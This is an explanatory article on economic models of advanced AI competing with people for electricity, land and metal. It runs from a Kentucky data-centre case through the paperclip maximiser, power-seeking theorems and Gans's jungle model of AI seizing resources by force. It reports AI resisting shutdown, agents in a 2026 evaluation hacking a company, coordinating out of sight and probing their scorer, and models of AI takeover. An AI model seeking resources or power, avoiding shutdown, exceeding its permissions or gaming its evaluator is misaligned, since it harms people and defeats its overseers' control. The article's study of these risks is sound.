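# Economic models of competition for resources between advanced AI and human production

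## Scarce resources and the AI systems that use them

Advanced AI systems run on computers, which need electricity, land, chips and metals that people also use for other things. Economists have modelled how competition between these systems and people affects the prices of these inputs, who earns the income from them, and whether people can still afford to live and produce. Some models treat AI as an unusually productive machine in an ordinary market. Economists developed others in response to a worry from philosophy that a very capable AI with a simple goal might take everything for itself. Both kinds use the same few terms, and a site in Kentucky where a data centre is replacing an aluminium smelter illustrates most of them.

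### One grid connection, two possible users

The smelter at Hawesville, on the Ohio River, ran from 1969 until 2022, when its owner, Century Aluminum, closed it, citing the price of natural gas after Russia's invasion of Ukraine (Plautz, 2026, *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access*). More than 600 people lost their jobs. The substation and high-voltage lines remained, with capacity for about 482 megawatts. In February 2026 Century sold the site to TeraWulf, a data-centre developer that began as a cryptocurrency miner. In July TeraWulf leased it for 20 years to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in a reported $19 billion deal (Skibell, 2026, *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky*). The state regulator approved the power contract on 21 August (TeraWulf, 2026), but the regional grid operator must still agree to the full 482 megawatts, according to Xataka's *De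 enorme fábrica de aluminio a centro de datos para IA*.

A megawatt-hour that goes into a server cannot also go into a smelting cell. Economists call electricity a rival resource because one user's use makes it unavailable to others. The grid connection is rival too. A recipe is not, since any number of cooks can follow it at once. Whoever uses a rival resource incurs an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use. A load of 482 megawatts, running flat out for a year, uses about 4.2 million megawatt-hours. According to the trade publication AlCircle, a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours, so the same electricity would make about 300,000 tonnes. That is somewhat more than the smelter's yearly capacity, which Metalnomist's *Century Hawesville Aluminum Smelter Sale Signals a Shift From Metal to Data* (2026) gives as 250,000 tonnes.

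But 250,000 tonnes a year almost certainly overstates what the data centre displaced. *Century Aluminum Sale to TeraWulf Brings New Data Center Plans* (Boling, 2026) reports that county officials repeatedly asked Century to restart the plant, and that the company replied that business conditions did not justify it. The realistic alternative in 2026 was an idle smelter with some chance of restarting if prices improved. The sale has more or less ended that chance, which was worth something, but a good deal less than a working smelter.

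Electricity prices explain most of Century's reluctance. According to S&P Global (2026), the finance chief of Alcoa, another aluminium producer, told a conference in December 2025 that smelters look for power at $30 to $40 per megawatt-hour, while data centres pay more than $100. She did not think existing smelters were competing directly with data centres, but she expected new ones to have trouble. Century's plans fit her view. Kentucky officials had hoped to get its next smelter, but the company chose Oklahoma, where electricity is cheaper.

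Tax estimates in TeraWulf's (2026) energy plan for the state government imply a rough electricity price for Hawesville itself. A 3% school tax on the site's electricity purchases should raise about $7 million a year at full operation. That implies purchases of about $233 million a year, or around $55 per megawatt-hour if the servers draw full power all year (and more if they do not). At $55, a smelter that can afford $40 loses $15 on every megawatt-hour, while a data centre that can afford $100 has $45 to spare, or about $190 million a year. The data centre figures are only illustrative, because the $100 is what data centres reportedly pay elsewhere.

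The surplus exists because ready-made connections of this size are scarce, and when several developers want one, their bidding passes part of the surplus to the connection's owner. Economists call this income rent, meaning what the owner of a scarce input receives because it is scarce. Century Aluminum's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, records a price of $200 million in cash plus a 6.8% stake in the data-centre company for about 750 acres. TeraWulf is clearing away the old smelter, so it was presumably paying for the land and the connection. The cash alone comes to roughly $415,000 per megawatt, most of which is best understood as years of future rent paid up front.

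Rent lasts longest on a fixed factor, an input whose total supply nobody can increase. Land is the standard example. The supply of grid connections is fixed only until more are built.

A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and quantities at which every buyer and seller takes prices as given and all markets clear, meaning that the amount on offer equals the amount people want to buy. Suppose that connected power at Hawesville cost $35. The smelter and the data centre would both want it, so demand would be 964 megawatts and supply only 482. The price would rise until the smelter dropped out, without anyone forcing it to. The connection would go to the user who can pay more, who may or may not be the one whose product people need more.

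Residents of Hancock County worry that the same mechanism will raise their own bills. One retiree in WKMS's *With more data centers on the horizon, communities worry about rising electricity* (2026) had paid $569 for a summer month and feared a bill twice that size. The contract gives residents considerable protection. The local utility buys the data centre's power on the regional wholesale market and passes the whole cost on to TeraWulf, which also pays more than $16 million a year in surcharges. TeraWulf concludes that other customers will pay nothing extra. That is plausible for the accounts of the two local utilities but less so for the wholesale market, where the data centre's 4.2 million megawatt-hours a year will compete with every other buyer's demand. A TeraWulf executive told Boling that the project was "not a new or incremental load", which is fair compared with 2021, but by 2026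 the smelter had been off for four years.

### The paperclip maximiser

Anthropic buys electricity because customers pay for what its servers produce. Economists call this derived demand, or demand for an input that comes from demand for the output. It is limited by how much output customers want and can afford. Some philosophers worry about a machine whose demand has no such limit.

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change that goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if it stopped caring about them. It eventually turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.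 In Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the machine starts out managing a factory's production, but the outcome is the same. The machine wants paperclips for their own sake, which makes them its final goal, and it has instrumental goals, such as metal, energy, land and its own survival, because they help it make paperclips. People are in danger because they occupy and use those resources, whether or not the machine has any feelings about people. Bostrom deliberately chose a silly final goal. His broader thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental ones, including acquiring resources.

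The machine in this story needs the world's metal and gets it without paying for anything. Economic models of AI differ mainly in whether AI systems buy, earn or seize the resources they use, which makes a large difference to everyone else.

### Capital, trader or taker

Most of the economics of AI treats AI as capital, meaning equipment that people own, rent out and replace. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, the economist Anton Korinek describes how the bottleneck in production has changed over time. Before the Industrial Revolution it was land, because populations grew until the land could support no more people, and labour was cheap. Industry made machines plentiful, so labour became the bottleneck and wages rose. If AI and robots can do human work, factories can reproduce labour too, and the bottleneck becomes whatever they cannot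 reproduce, which Korinek lists as land, raw materials "and perhaps energy". Computers and human labour may then become cheaper relative to food, housing and power.

Hawesville today fits this family of models because people own the site and the servers, and a company run by people signed the lease. In these models, the AI system has no goals of its own. It has no budget, buys nothing for itself, and has no preference about what happens to its owner. Any harm would come through prices and who owns what.

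A model can instead treat the AI as a trader that sells its services, keeps the proceeds, and spends them on electricity, hardware and perhaps more copies of itself. Its wants may have nothing to do with human wants, and it can outbid a household for power just as a data centre can outbid a smelter, but it still has to pay for what it uses. In such models, people can grow richer or poorer as machines multiply, but the models assume that the machines will keep respecting contracts even when they have become far more capable than the people who enforce them.

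Economic models usually assume that everyone finds it advantageous to take part in a market. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objects in *AI and the paperclip problem* (2018) that a superintelligence might do better by using its power. His formal model, in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), borrows the "jungle" that the economic theorists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described in 2007, where strength replaces exchange. A stronger agent can take whatever a weaker one holds. A jungle equilibrium is an allocation from which no agent gains by taking anything more, and prices play no part in it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) also treats AI as an agent that can take resources.

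The jungle model also has limitations. Its basic version assumes that using force takes no resources and that the weak cannot band together against the strong. It also gives people a fixed stock of resources, so robbing them does not reduce future production. Gans later assumes that acquiring strength takes resources, which changes some of his conclusions about when an AI would seize them from others.

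The same 482 megawatts illustrate why the choice of model matters. Suppose an AI system values the connection more than any other user does. If property rights hold, it has to outbid the others, and its payment becomes someone's income, which benefits Century's shareholders. If it can take the connection by force, Century gets nothing. The physical outcome is the same in both cases, but what people own afterwards differs, and so do the policies that might help them. Taxes and shares in the scarce inputs are sensible responses to an AI system that pays for what it uses, but they are of little use against one that can't be made to pay.

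Markets are not necessarily safe. A person who owns nothing except the ability to work can be outbid for food and heating even if everyone honours every contract. Property rights also depend on somebody's power to enforce them. For example, the Hawesville contract says that in the most serious level of grid emergency, the utility must cut off the data centre before any rural customer, but this protects people only while people control the switch.

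### What the results depend on

In these models, how people fare depends largely on whether the supply of the contested input can grow, who owns it, and whether the AI needs anything that people make.

To serve TeraWulf's second Kentucky project, the utility Kentucky Power plans to build two transmission lines and a substation, Tate (2026) reports in *KY Power will build new infrastructure to support TeraWulf data center project*. The utility has also asked regulators to approve a $2.81 billion gas-fired power plant for the site, according to The Louisville Focal's *Kentucky Power Seeks Approval for $2.8 Billion Gas Plant* (2026). The supply of electricity can evidently grow, though with a delay and at a cost that somebody has to bear. When producers can make more of an input at roughly the same cost per unit, extra demand from AI eventually leads to extra supply, and most of the rent disappears.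 Extra demand for land, by contrast, only raises its price. Korinek's "perhaps" before energy therefore matters a lot, since a model that treats energy like land will predict much higher power prices than one that treats it like steel.

Hancock County had no claim on the smelter site, and its officials learned who the buyer was only shortly before the sale closed. Local public bodies will collect taxes, which TeraWulf puts at more than $22 million in the first full year, but the sale price went to Century. In Northumberland, England, by contrast, the council had kept an option to buy back the site of a failed battery-factory project for £4 million, according to Just Auto. When the investment firm Blackstone wanted that land for a data centre, the proposed deal included a £110 million local fund and an amendment to the council's option (Green and Murray, 2024, *Britishvolt ESS gigafactory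 plan dead after Blackstone buys site for data centre*). A similar scarcity produced a windfall in both places, and how much of it the public could claim depended on whether local government held a legal claim to the site. Economists have a more general version of this result, in which people who own the fixed factor can prosper even while machines drive wages down.

AI currently needs a great deal from people. TeraWulf expects to employ about 95 people at Hawesville, a fraction of the smelter's workforce, but the servers need chips, maintenance and paying customers, and data centres are large buyers of aluminium. An AI system that depends on people in these ways loses something when they stop producing, even if it cares nothing for them. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) describes the opposite extreme, an economy without humans. Almost all demand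 in that economy comes from firms investing in their own growth. This demand persists because competition favours the firms that grow fastest, although the growth no longer serves any purpose.

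## When a goal makes an AI system want more resources

An AI system pursuing a goal of its own would have no customers to limit its demand for resources. Its demand would depend on how far extra resources advance the goal and on what they cost, both of which economists know how to analyze.

### Why almost any goal calls for resources

Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", or tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, including tendencies to acquire resources and use them efficiently. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, is a chess-playing robot that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. The robot will resist being switched off because it can't play chess while it is off. It will also try to get more space, time, energy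 and matter, even if nobody programmed it to be greedy, because these would help with chess, as they would with almost any goal. Nothing in its goal gives it a reason to care who gets hurt.

Bostrom (2012) used much the same argument in *The Superintelligent Will* for his thesis of instrumental convergence, which he limited to "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Hardly anyone has an urge to file a tax return, but most people file one because the trouble from not filing would interfere with other things they want.

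Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could use more matter and energy than it needs to run itself, for example to think faster, keep backups and build defences. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to guard the planet and to work out better plans for it. He accepts that the returns to such projects may decline steeply, but he expects expansion to continue because a space probe that copies itself would make distant resources very easy to obtain. He also notes that an agent without the technology to gather resources easily may do better to leave them where they are, and that an agent that arrives after its competitors may find nothing left to gather.

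Impatience would not necessarily stop the expansion. Economists describe impatience with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of one unit of payoff next period. Bostrom points out that discounting shrinks the cost of a future probe along with its payoff. Suppose a probe launched a century from now will cost 1 and bring in resources worth 2 at the time of launch. An agent that values anything that distant at a tenth of its later value will count the cost as 0.1 and the gain as 0.2, so it will still plan to send the probe.

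### How much an agent would buy

The chess robot's demand for energy is a derived demand, because energy is useful to it only for playing chess. Let V(R) be the best result that an agent can achieve for its goal with a quantity R of resources. V cannot fall as R rises, because the agent can leave the extra resources unused and do what it would have done with less. This part of instrumental convergence holds for nearly any goal, as long as unused resources do no harm. A stockpile that alarms people who can shut the agent down would be an exception. But V may rise quickly, slowly or not at all. How much the agent will give up for one more unit of resources depends on the unit's marginal product, which is the amount it adds to V.

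Suppose an agent's goal is worth 20√R when it uses R units of resources, and each unit costs 1 on the same scale. An agent with a single goal cares about the price only because what it pays could have served the goal in some other way. The 100th unit adds about 1.003, so it is just worth buying. The 101st adds about 0.998, so the agent stops at 100. More generally, the marginal product is 10/√R, and setting this equal to a price p gives R = (10/p)². At a price of 2, the agent buys only 25 units.

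With other goals, each extra unit of a resource is worth the same however many the agent already has. If each unit adds 3 to the goal, the agent buys all it can at any price below 3 and nothing at any price above 3. A paperclip maximiser is roughly like this, provided that doubling its metal, energy and machinery doubles its output. A tax that raises the price from 1 to 2 does not reduce how much such an agent wants, although a budget of 100 then buys 50 units instead of 100.

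In a market, even this agent won't necessarily end up with everything. Its purchases push up the price, and once the price passes 3, the agent leaves the remaining units to buyers who value them more. It gets everything only if nobody else is willing and able to pay 3.

Diminishing returns protect other users only while resources have a price. In the square-root example, the agent wants 10,000 units at a price of 0.1 and a million at a price of 0.01. At a price of zero it takes whatever exists, because even the billionth unit adds a little value. Bostrom's argument about cheap space probes relies on this point, which also explains why it matters so much whether an AI can seize resources without cost.

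### Whether a million paperclips would be enough

Some goals satiate, meaning that beyond a certain quantity extra resources add nothing. A machine whose only task is to make one million paperclips, at about a gram of steel each, needs roughly a tonne of steel and the equipment to shape it. In Gans's jungle model, where the strong can take what the weak hold, the AI takes everything only if it would still benefit from one more unit after acquiring all the resources in the economy. If it has enough before that point, people keep something, although perhaps less than they started with.

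Technology can also limit which resources an AI can use. Paperclips require particular metals, so with present methods even a paperclip maximiser has no use for most of what people own. Gans shows that this may not last, because the AI can spend resources on learning to make paperclips from other materials. It keeps spending until the last unit spent makes exactly one more unit of resources usable. For instance, if spending θ gives the AI access to 20√θ in total, it will spend 100 on research, obtain 200, and have 100 left for paperclips.

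Bostrom argues that an AI with a modest goal could still use a lot of resources. In Gans's account of Bostrom's 2014 book, an AI with a target of one million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has reached it, because it may have miscounted, so it makes extra ones to be safe. If the target is exactly one million, it builds more and more computing hardware to check the count, which could eventually consume all resources. Bostrom's 2012 paper makes the same argument about 32 paperclips, saying that the agent keeps testing whether it has met its goal if doing so has no relevant downside for it and no other action has a higher expected value.

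Suppose that success is worth 1, that the first count leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, and that each further round of checking and repair removes nine tenths of the remaining risk. The first extra round adds 0.0009 to the expected value, the second 0.00009 and the third 0.000009. The agent stops after two extra rounds if each one uses resources worth 0.00001 to it, and never stops if the rounds use nothing it values.

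It is not obvious why using more resources would count against the agent's goal. An agent that wants only its million paperclips has no other use for its money or metal, so it gives up nothing it values by spending them on another check. If it earned income in a market, it would spend all of it on becoming more certain that it had met its goal. The designers could include a penalty for resource use in the goal. Otherwise, the agent has a reason to hold back only if using more resources endangers the goal. If taking over another power station carries a 0.0001 chance that people will notice and melt down the paperclips, then a 0.00009 increase in the probability of success is not worth the risk. Bostrom's argument therefore works well for an agent that nobody can hurt, but it is weaker when people can still obstruct the agent.

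### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to replace the vague phrase "almost any goal" with a claim they could prove. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, asked what an agent would do with a part of the world it does not care about. Their model universe consists of separate regions. The agent acts in every region at each step, and its actions can use up resources or produce new ones, which it can use in any region. It scores the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest total score. One region, which we can imagine as the one where people live, gets the same score whatever happens there.

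Suppose the agent could do something in that region that returns at least the resources it uses, as solar panels eventually return the energy used to make them, and could do it with resources it would otherwise leave idle. Then at least one of the agent's best plans includes doing it. This result is weak because the agent may have no use for the resources it gets back, and another equally good plan may leave the region alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares get a stronger result by also assuming that the region's resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. In that case, every best plan takes something from the region.

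The result still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose in the region. Suppose the agent can score 50 elsewhere without the region's resources and 60 with them, a gain of 10. If the region's own score can vary by only 4 points, the agent will certainly take some of the resources. If that score can vary by 12, the theorem does not determine what the agent will do.

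All of this establishes that the agent takes something. To show near-total consumption, the paper relies on an example, a universe made of bits that are each 1, 0 or burnt. Burning a bit permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, enough to turn a 0 into a 1 elsewhere. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in every region but one. If the region it ignores has 8 bits and the others contain at least 8 zeros, every best plan burns at least 7 of the 8. With only 3 zeros elsewhere, the agent could burn 3 bits and leave the other 5 alone without any loss. The agent's indifference leaves it free to burn the region, but how much it burns depends on how many bits it still wants to turn into 1s elsewhere. People aren't safe if the agent cares about their region either. It will then burn or set to 1 all but at most one of the bits there, which is good for them only if they want 1s.

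Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue that a powerful AI would not leave Earth alone just because space has more resources, since it could exploit both. On their account, Earth is safe only if stripping it would take more resources than it yields. They find this implausible because every square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day (about 3 kilowatt-hours) and holds perhaps ten times as much energy in living matter.

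An economist would object that using machinery in one region means giving up what it could have produced elsewhere. The model largely avoids this trade-off by letting the agent act in all regions at once. With a limited number of machines, the agent would start wherever a machine produces most, which might not be Earth. But machines that can build more machines would not stay scarce for ever, so scarcity may only delay the agent's use of Earth's resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves acknowledge that no real system can maximise perfectly, and that their results may have little bearing on the plans a limited algorithm would find.

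In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) counted goals using Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function represents a goal by assigning a number to every state, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible over time.

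Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one permanent state, or stay on and choose between two other permanent states. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three states, and in four of them the agent can reach the best state only by staying on. So a patient agent would avoid shutdown for two thirds of these goals, without placing any value on survival.

Turner and colleagues prove a more general version for cases where the futures that one action makes possible include a copy of all those the other makes possible, plus others. Shuffling the rewards of any reward function among the states in every possible way produces a set of reward functions, at least half of which make the action with more futures optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the figure to three quarters for avoiding a dead end in one small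 environment. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for the video-game character Pac-Man to die immediately.

Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by how well an agent starting there would do on average across many goals. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With n such places, power is n/(n + 1), so a second option adds about 0.17 and an eleventh adds less than 0.01. Extra options therefore have diminishing returns in this setting, much as resources do in the square-root example. An agent also needs some patience to tend to seek power. When rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, an agent in the paper's main example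 that looks only one step ahead is as likely to choose the branch with fewer options as the one with more.

These theorems assume perfect play in a known environment, and "most" in them refers to a count of possible reward functions. Developers do not choose goals at random, and the goal a system actually acquires may belong to the minority. Turner and colleagues leave extending the results to trained, real-world systems for future work. The environments also have no prices or property, so we cannot use the theorems to estimate how much an agent would pay for an additional option.

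The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that random goals support much less of Bostrom's list than one might think. If an agent's desires are random, he concludes, we should not give better than even odds that it will make choices that promote its own survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resource acquisition. If being rich and being poor are just two ways the world could turn out, a random goal is as likely to favour one as the other.

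A critic replied that none of Gallow's models includes an action like the ones on Bostrom's list. The objection has some merit. If riches can buy any of three outcomes and poverty leads only to a fourth, riches serve a randomly chosen goal better three times out of four. This example seems to fit electricity and metal better than Gallow's models do, because both are useful for so many ends. It would fit a specialised input, such as a paperclip press, less well. Either way, calculations with random desires are weak evidence about systems whose developers are trying to give them particular ones.

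### An agent that watches its costs

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, suggests that economising may be another convergent instrumental goal, alongside acquiring resources and staying switched on. In his example, an AI that places no weight on human welfare wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips. It will reach its goal more fully if it gets the zinc in the cheapest way, and the same would be true of almost any other goal and input. If he is right, even an AI with a strange or unknown final goal would respond to costs, and people could influence it by changing them.

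*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) observes that an efficiency improvement requires resources only once but benefits a system for the rest of its life, so a chess robot should look for better search algorithms as early as possible. An agent can even save resources by giving up some of its intelligence. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

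Greater efficiency can lead an AI to use more resources. Suppose the AI in the square-root example discovers a method that gets twice as much out of every unit. At a price of 1, it now buys 200 units instead of 100, because each one has become more useful. But a machine with a fixed target of a million paperclips can make them with half the steel if each paperclip needs half as much (setting aside the problem of certainty).

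The most efficient way for an AI to get resources may be terrible for everyone else. Self-Aware Systems lists trade as one way to get resources from others, along with manipulation, theft, domination and murder. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise conclude that their agent would trade with people only while trade gained it more than taking their resources would. Thompson's point is reassuring to the extent that people can make theft unprofitable, which becomes harder as the AI gets stronger.

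### Experiments with AI agents

Thompson cites several papers from 2023 to 2025 as evidence that even rudimentary AI systems can pursue, or show interest in, goals such as gaining power. *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, August 2026) studied something closer to an economy. It used 24 small simulated worlds, each with six agents running on language models from the GPT or DeepSeek families. Each agent began with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day and used another 0.08 each time it called its model. It dropped out when its energy reached zero. An agent that did nothing would have run out on day 13 of a possible 25. New energy came only from solving three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents could exchange messages, give each other energy, vote and stand for office, and the researchers did not prescribe any social or economic strategy.

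In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, agents gave energy away 86 times, for a total of about 135 units. In 34 cases the recipient could not otherwise have met the next daily charge, and 30 of those recipients survived it. The agents were not simply hoarding, but they were not especially good at economising either. They earned 944 units from puzzles and used nearly 1,470 on 18,349 model calls, at 0.08 each. The average agent lasted about 11 days, less than if it had done nothing, although an agent has to call its model to take any action.

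Agents showed clearer signs of acquisitiveness when they controlled the work. In half of these worlds, an elected leader assigned the puzzles. In the other half, the agents held the same elections but a program assigned puzzles at random. Leaders with real control gave themselves more puzzles. Inequality in work and energy was also higher in their worlds, by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1, though this difference only just met the standard of statistical significance that Zhang and Shang had registered (p = 0.025). Leaders also did some good, as puzzles went unassigned on fewer days.

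The set-up created much of the agents' need for resources. Agents used up energy just by existing, were removed when they ran out, and in the main version were told to survive. In four additional worlds, Zhang and Shang deleted the instruction to survive, and rescues continued at about the same rate. In four others, they still displayed energy balances, but running out had no consequences. Transfers fell to 1, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where energy still mattered. Derived demand predicts this drop, because energy no longer had any use.

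In the same four worlds, the agents held 89 contested elections and made 36 promises about who would get puzzles, even though the puzzles now yielded only useless energy. Derived demand does not easily explain this. Perhaps the agents valued the puzzles for their own sake, which would not be very surprising in models trained to complete tasks. They may also have treated the displayed balance as a score.

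None of this directly tests whether agents accumulate more than they need. Agents could use energy for little besides continuing to participate, and few had much to spare. The closest test was a single world without puzzles, where leaders chose among packs of public resources eight times and took the largest pack seven times. All six agents in that world eventually reached a separate limit on model calls with energy left over, so they had more than they could use. One world is weak evidence, but the result fits the zero-price case, which predicts that agents take the maximum when they give up nothing to get it.

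More striking evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in September that the agents had worked hard to get better internet infrastructure, often on the grounds that it might be useful to the group in general. This resembles the behaviour Omohundro predicted more closely than anything in Zhang and Shang's worlds. But the agents were working on hacking tasks that, by mistake, had no legitimate solution, and METR thought they attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.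 Without a comparison group on ordinary tasks, it is hard to tell how much of this behaviour came from general reasoning about useful resources and how much from being assigned hacking tasks.

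## Taking resources by force, and the risk of delegating that power

An AI system that wants more metal or electricity than it can afford might try to take it by force. Gans studies this possibility with the jungle model, which began partly as a criticism of how economists praise markets.

### An economy run on strength

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) keeps the textbook model of exchange but replaces its initial list of who owns what with a ranking of agents by strength, which everybody knows. In a jungle equilibrium, nobody can gain by taking unclaimed goods or those of someone weaker.

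*No Prices No Games!* (Richter and Rubinstein, 2024) restates the model using houses, which make the simplest example. Suppose Ann is stronger than Ben, who is stronger than Cara. Ann and Ben both like the riverside house best and the hilltop house second, Cara likes the hilltop house best, and nobody wants the house by the motorway. Ann takes the riverside house, Ben takes the hilltop house, and Cara gets the one by the motorway. This happens even if Cara starts in the riverside house, because she knows she would lose a fight with Ann and so moves out. In a market, Cara would do much better from the same start. If Ben owned the hilltop house, she would swap with him, and Ann would stay by the motorway.

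The jungle outcome is efficient, meaning that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. For example, moving Cara to the hilltop would hurt Ben. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that efficiency holds for a wide class of jungles, and textbooks cite the same property in favour of markets. Rubinstein describes the paper as a rhetorical exercise about the message that economics students absorb from such theorems. Efficiency is a weak argument for the jungle outcome, since an allocation that gives everything to a paperclip maximiser is also efficient.

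Wealth can determine who gets first choice in a market, just as strength does when people take things by force. In another of their examples, a chief owns all the houses and wants only gold, while the merchants have gold and want only houses. The merchants choose houses in order of wealth, starting with the richest, but unlike people who take houses by force, they have to pay the chief.

Piccione and Rubinstein also assume that each agent can consume only a limited amount, since, they argue, people face physical limits on consumption. Without this assumption, they write, the strongest agent would get all the resources and the equilibrium would be uninteresting. Bostrom worries about this case, because a paperclip maximiser has no such limit.

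### When the strongest agent never has enough

Gans circulated his version of the jungle model in 2017, revised it in 2018, and published it in *AI & Society* in 2026. The model has one AI and a large population of people, ranked by strength from 0 to 1. Proposition 1 is that if the AI is stronger than every person and would still gain from more after taking all there is, the only equilibrium is one in which it ends up with everything.

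Gans omits the proof as trivial, and the proposition is close to a restatement of Bostrom's story. It is useful mainly for separating appetite from strength, since people keep some resources if the AI falls short in either. Research can widen an AI's appetite, but a wider appetite doesn't make it stronger. A newly activated paperclip AI has no special means of taking things from people or stopping them from taking things from it. Gans therefore sets its initial strength at zero and requires it to use resources to gain more.

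### What strength costs

Suppose people are ranked by strength from 0 to 1 and hold equal shares of 100 units of resources. An AI that reaches strength y can seize 100y units, because it can rob everyone ranked below y. The AI chooses y to maximize 100y − c(y), where c(y) is the cost of reaching that strength.

If c(y) = 40y², an AI with a strength of 0.5 seizes 50 units and uses 10 to do so, which leaves 40. Each small increase in strength brings in resources at a rate of 100 and uses them at a rate of 80y, which never exceeds 80, so the AI keeps increasing its strength until y = 1. It then seizes all 100 units, leaving people with nothing, and uses 40 of them for strength and 60 for paperclips.

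If c(y) = 60y², the cost of a small increase is 120y, which passes 100 at y = 0.83. The AI stops there, seizes 83 units and keeps about 42 after costs. The table adds a third case, in which strength costs twice as much again (all figures are rounded).

| Cost of strength y | Strength chosen | Seized | Spent on strength | Left for paperclips | Left with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40y² | 1.00 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
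| 60y² | 0.83 | 83 | 42 | 42 | 17 |
| 120y² | 0.42 | 42 | 21 | 21 | 58 |

Raising the cost of strength protects the strongest people first. When the cost rises from 40y² to 60y², the strongest sixth of the population keep their 17 units, while everyone else still loses everything. The AI also spends slightly more on strength than before. To protect the weakest person, the AI's first small increase in strength would have to cost more than it brings in. A cost of 110y would achieve this, because each unit of strength would cost 110 and yield 100.

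The distribution of wealth matters too. Suppose holdings fall steadily as strength rises, from a rate of 200 for the weakest people to 0 for the strongest, with the total still 100. With a cost of 40y², the AI now stops at a strength of about 0.71, having seized about 92 units. It leaves the strongest 29% alone because they hold too little to justify the cost of taking it.

Under Proposition 2, the AI builds enough strength to reach the top rank if, at every rank, the resources it gains from a little more strength exceed the cost of that strength. Gans also gives an alternative, which requires this only at the top rank, provided that people's holdings never rise faster with rank than the marginal cost of strength does. The alternative is a special case of the first condition, because if the gap between gain and marginal cost never widens with rank and is still positive at the top, it must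 be positive at every lower rank. The 40y² example meets both conditions, but the 60y² example fails at the top rank, where the marginal cost is 120 and the gain is 100.

Another requirement is that the first step be free, because the AI starts with nothing and has to pay for each increase in strength out of what it has already taken. If the first example had a fixed cost of 5 units, making the total cost 5 + 40y², the AI would still come out 55 units ahead if it could seize everything, but it couldn't pay the first 5. Gans remarks that philosophers usually get around this by having the AI persuade people or trade with them. The requirement doesn't seem like much of an obstacle. An AI that could earn or borrow 5 units would get past it, so it protects people mainly from an AI that has neither income nor backers.

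### A control problem for machines

People who switch on a powerful AI risk losing control of it. Gans defines a control problem by three conditions: the AI wants something different from the person who switches it on, it is stronger than that person, and it wants more resources than that person and everyone no stronger hold in total. If all three conditions hold, the person loses everything. In the example with equal shares, people ranked 0.3 or below hold 30 units in total. If someone ranked 0.3 switches on an AI that takes from the weakest first, it will be satisfied before it reaches them if it wants only 20 units, but not if it wants 50.

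The definition doesn't require that agent to be human. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with narrower goals, and that to become more powerful it must switch on one that specialises in power. He bases this on the economic case for the division of labour, which he traces for mental work to Charles Babbage in 1832. A paperclip AI might switch on a research specialist that learns to convert wood into material for paperclips, or a power specialist that attacks buildings and pulls them down for their metal.

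Proposition 3 is that, under these assumptions, the paperclip AI will never switch on the power specialist. Suppose the paperclip AI has earned 5 units through trade, and the specialist could rob everybody. The specialist wants only power, so it would take those 5 units too and put everything it has into gaining more power. The paperclip AI would be too weak to stop it. A rule requiring the specialist to hand over anything it does not use for power would not help, because it would use everything. The paperclip AI would therefore make no paperclips, whereas it can make some with its 5 units if it leaves the specialist off.

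A research specialist poses no such threat because it has no power, so the paperclip AI can withhold resources from it. The paperclip AI will not switch on a power specialist of its own either, because it would then face the same problem. It can therefore become much better at making paperclips, but it will stay weak. Proposition 3 holds even if gaining enough strength for a complete takeover takes too many resources, as long as the power specialist can become strong enough to rob the AI that switched it on.

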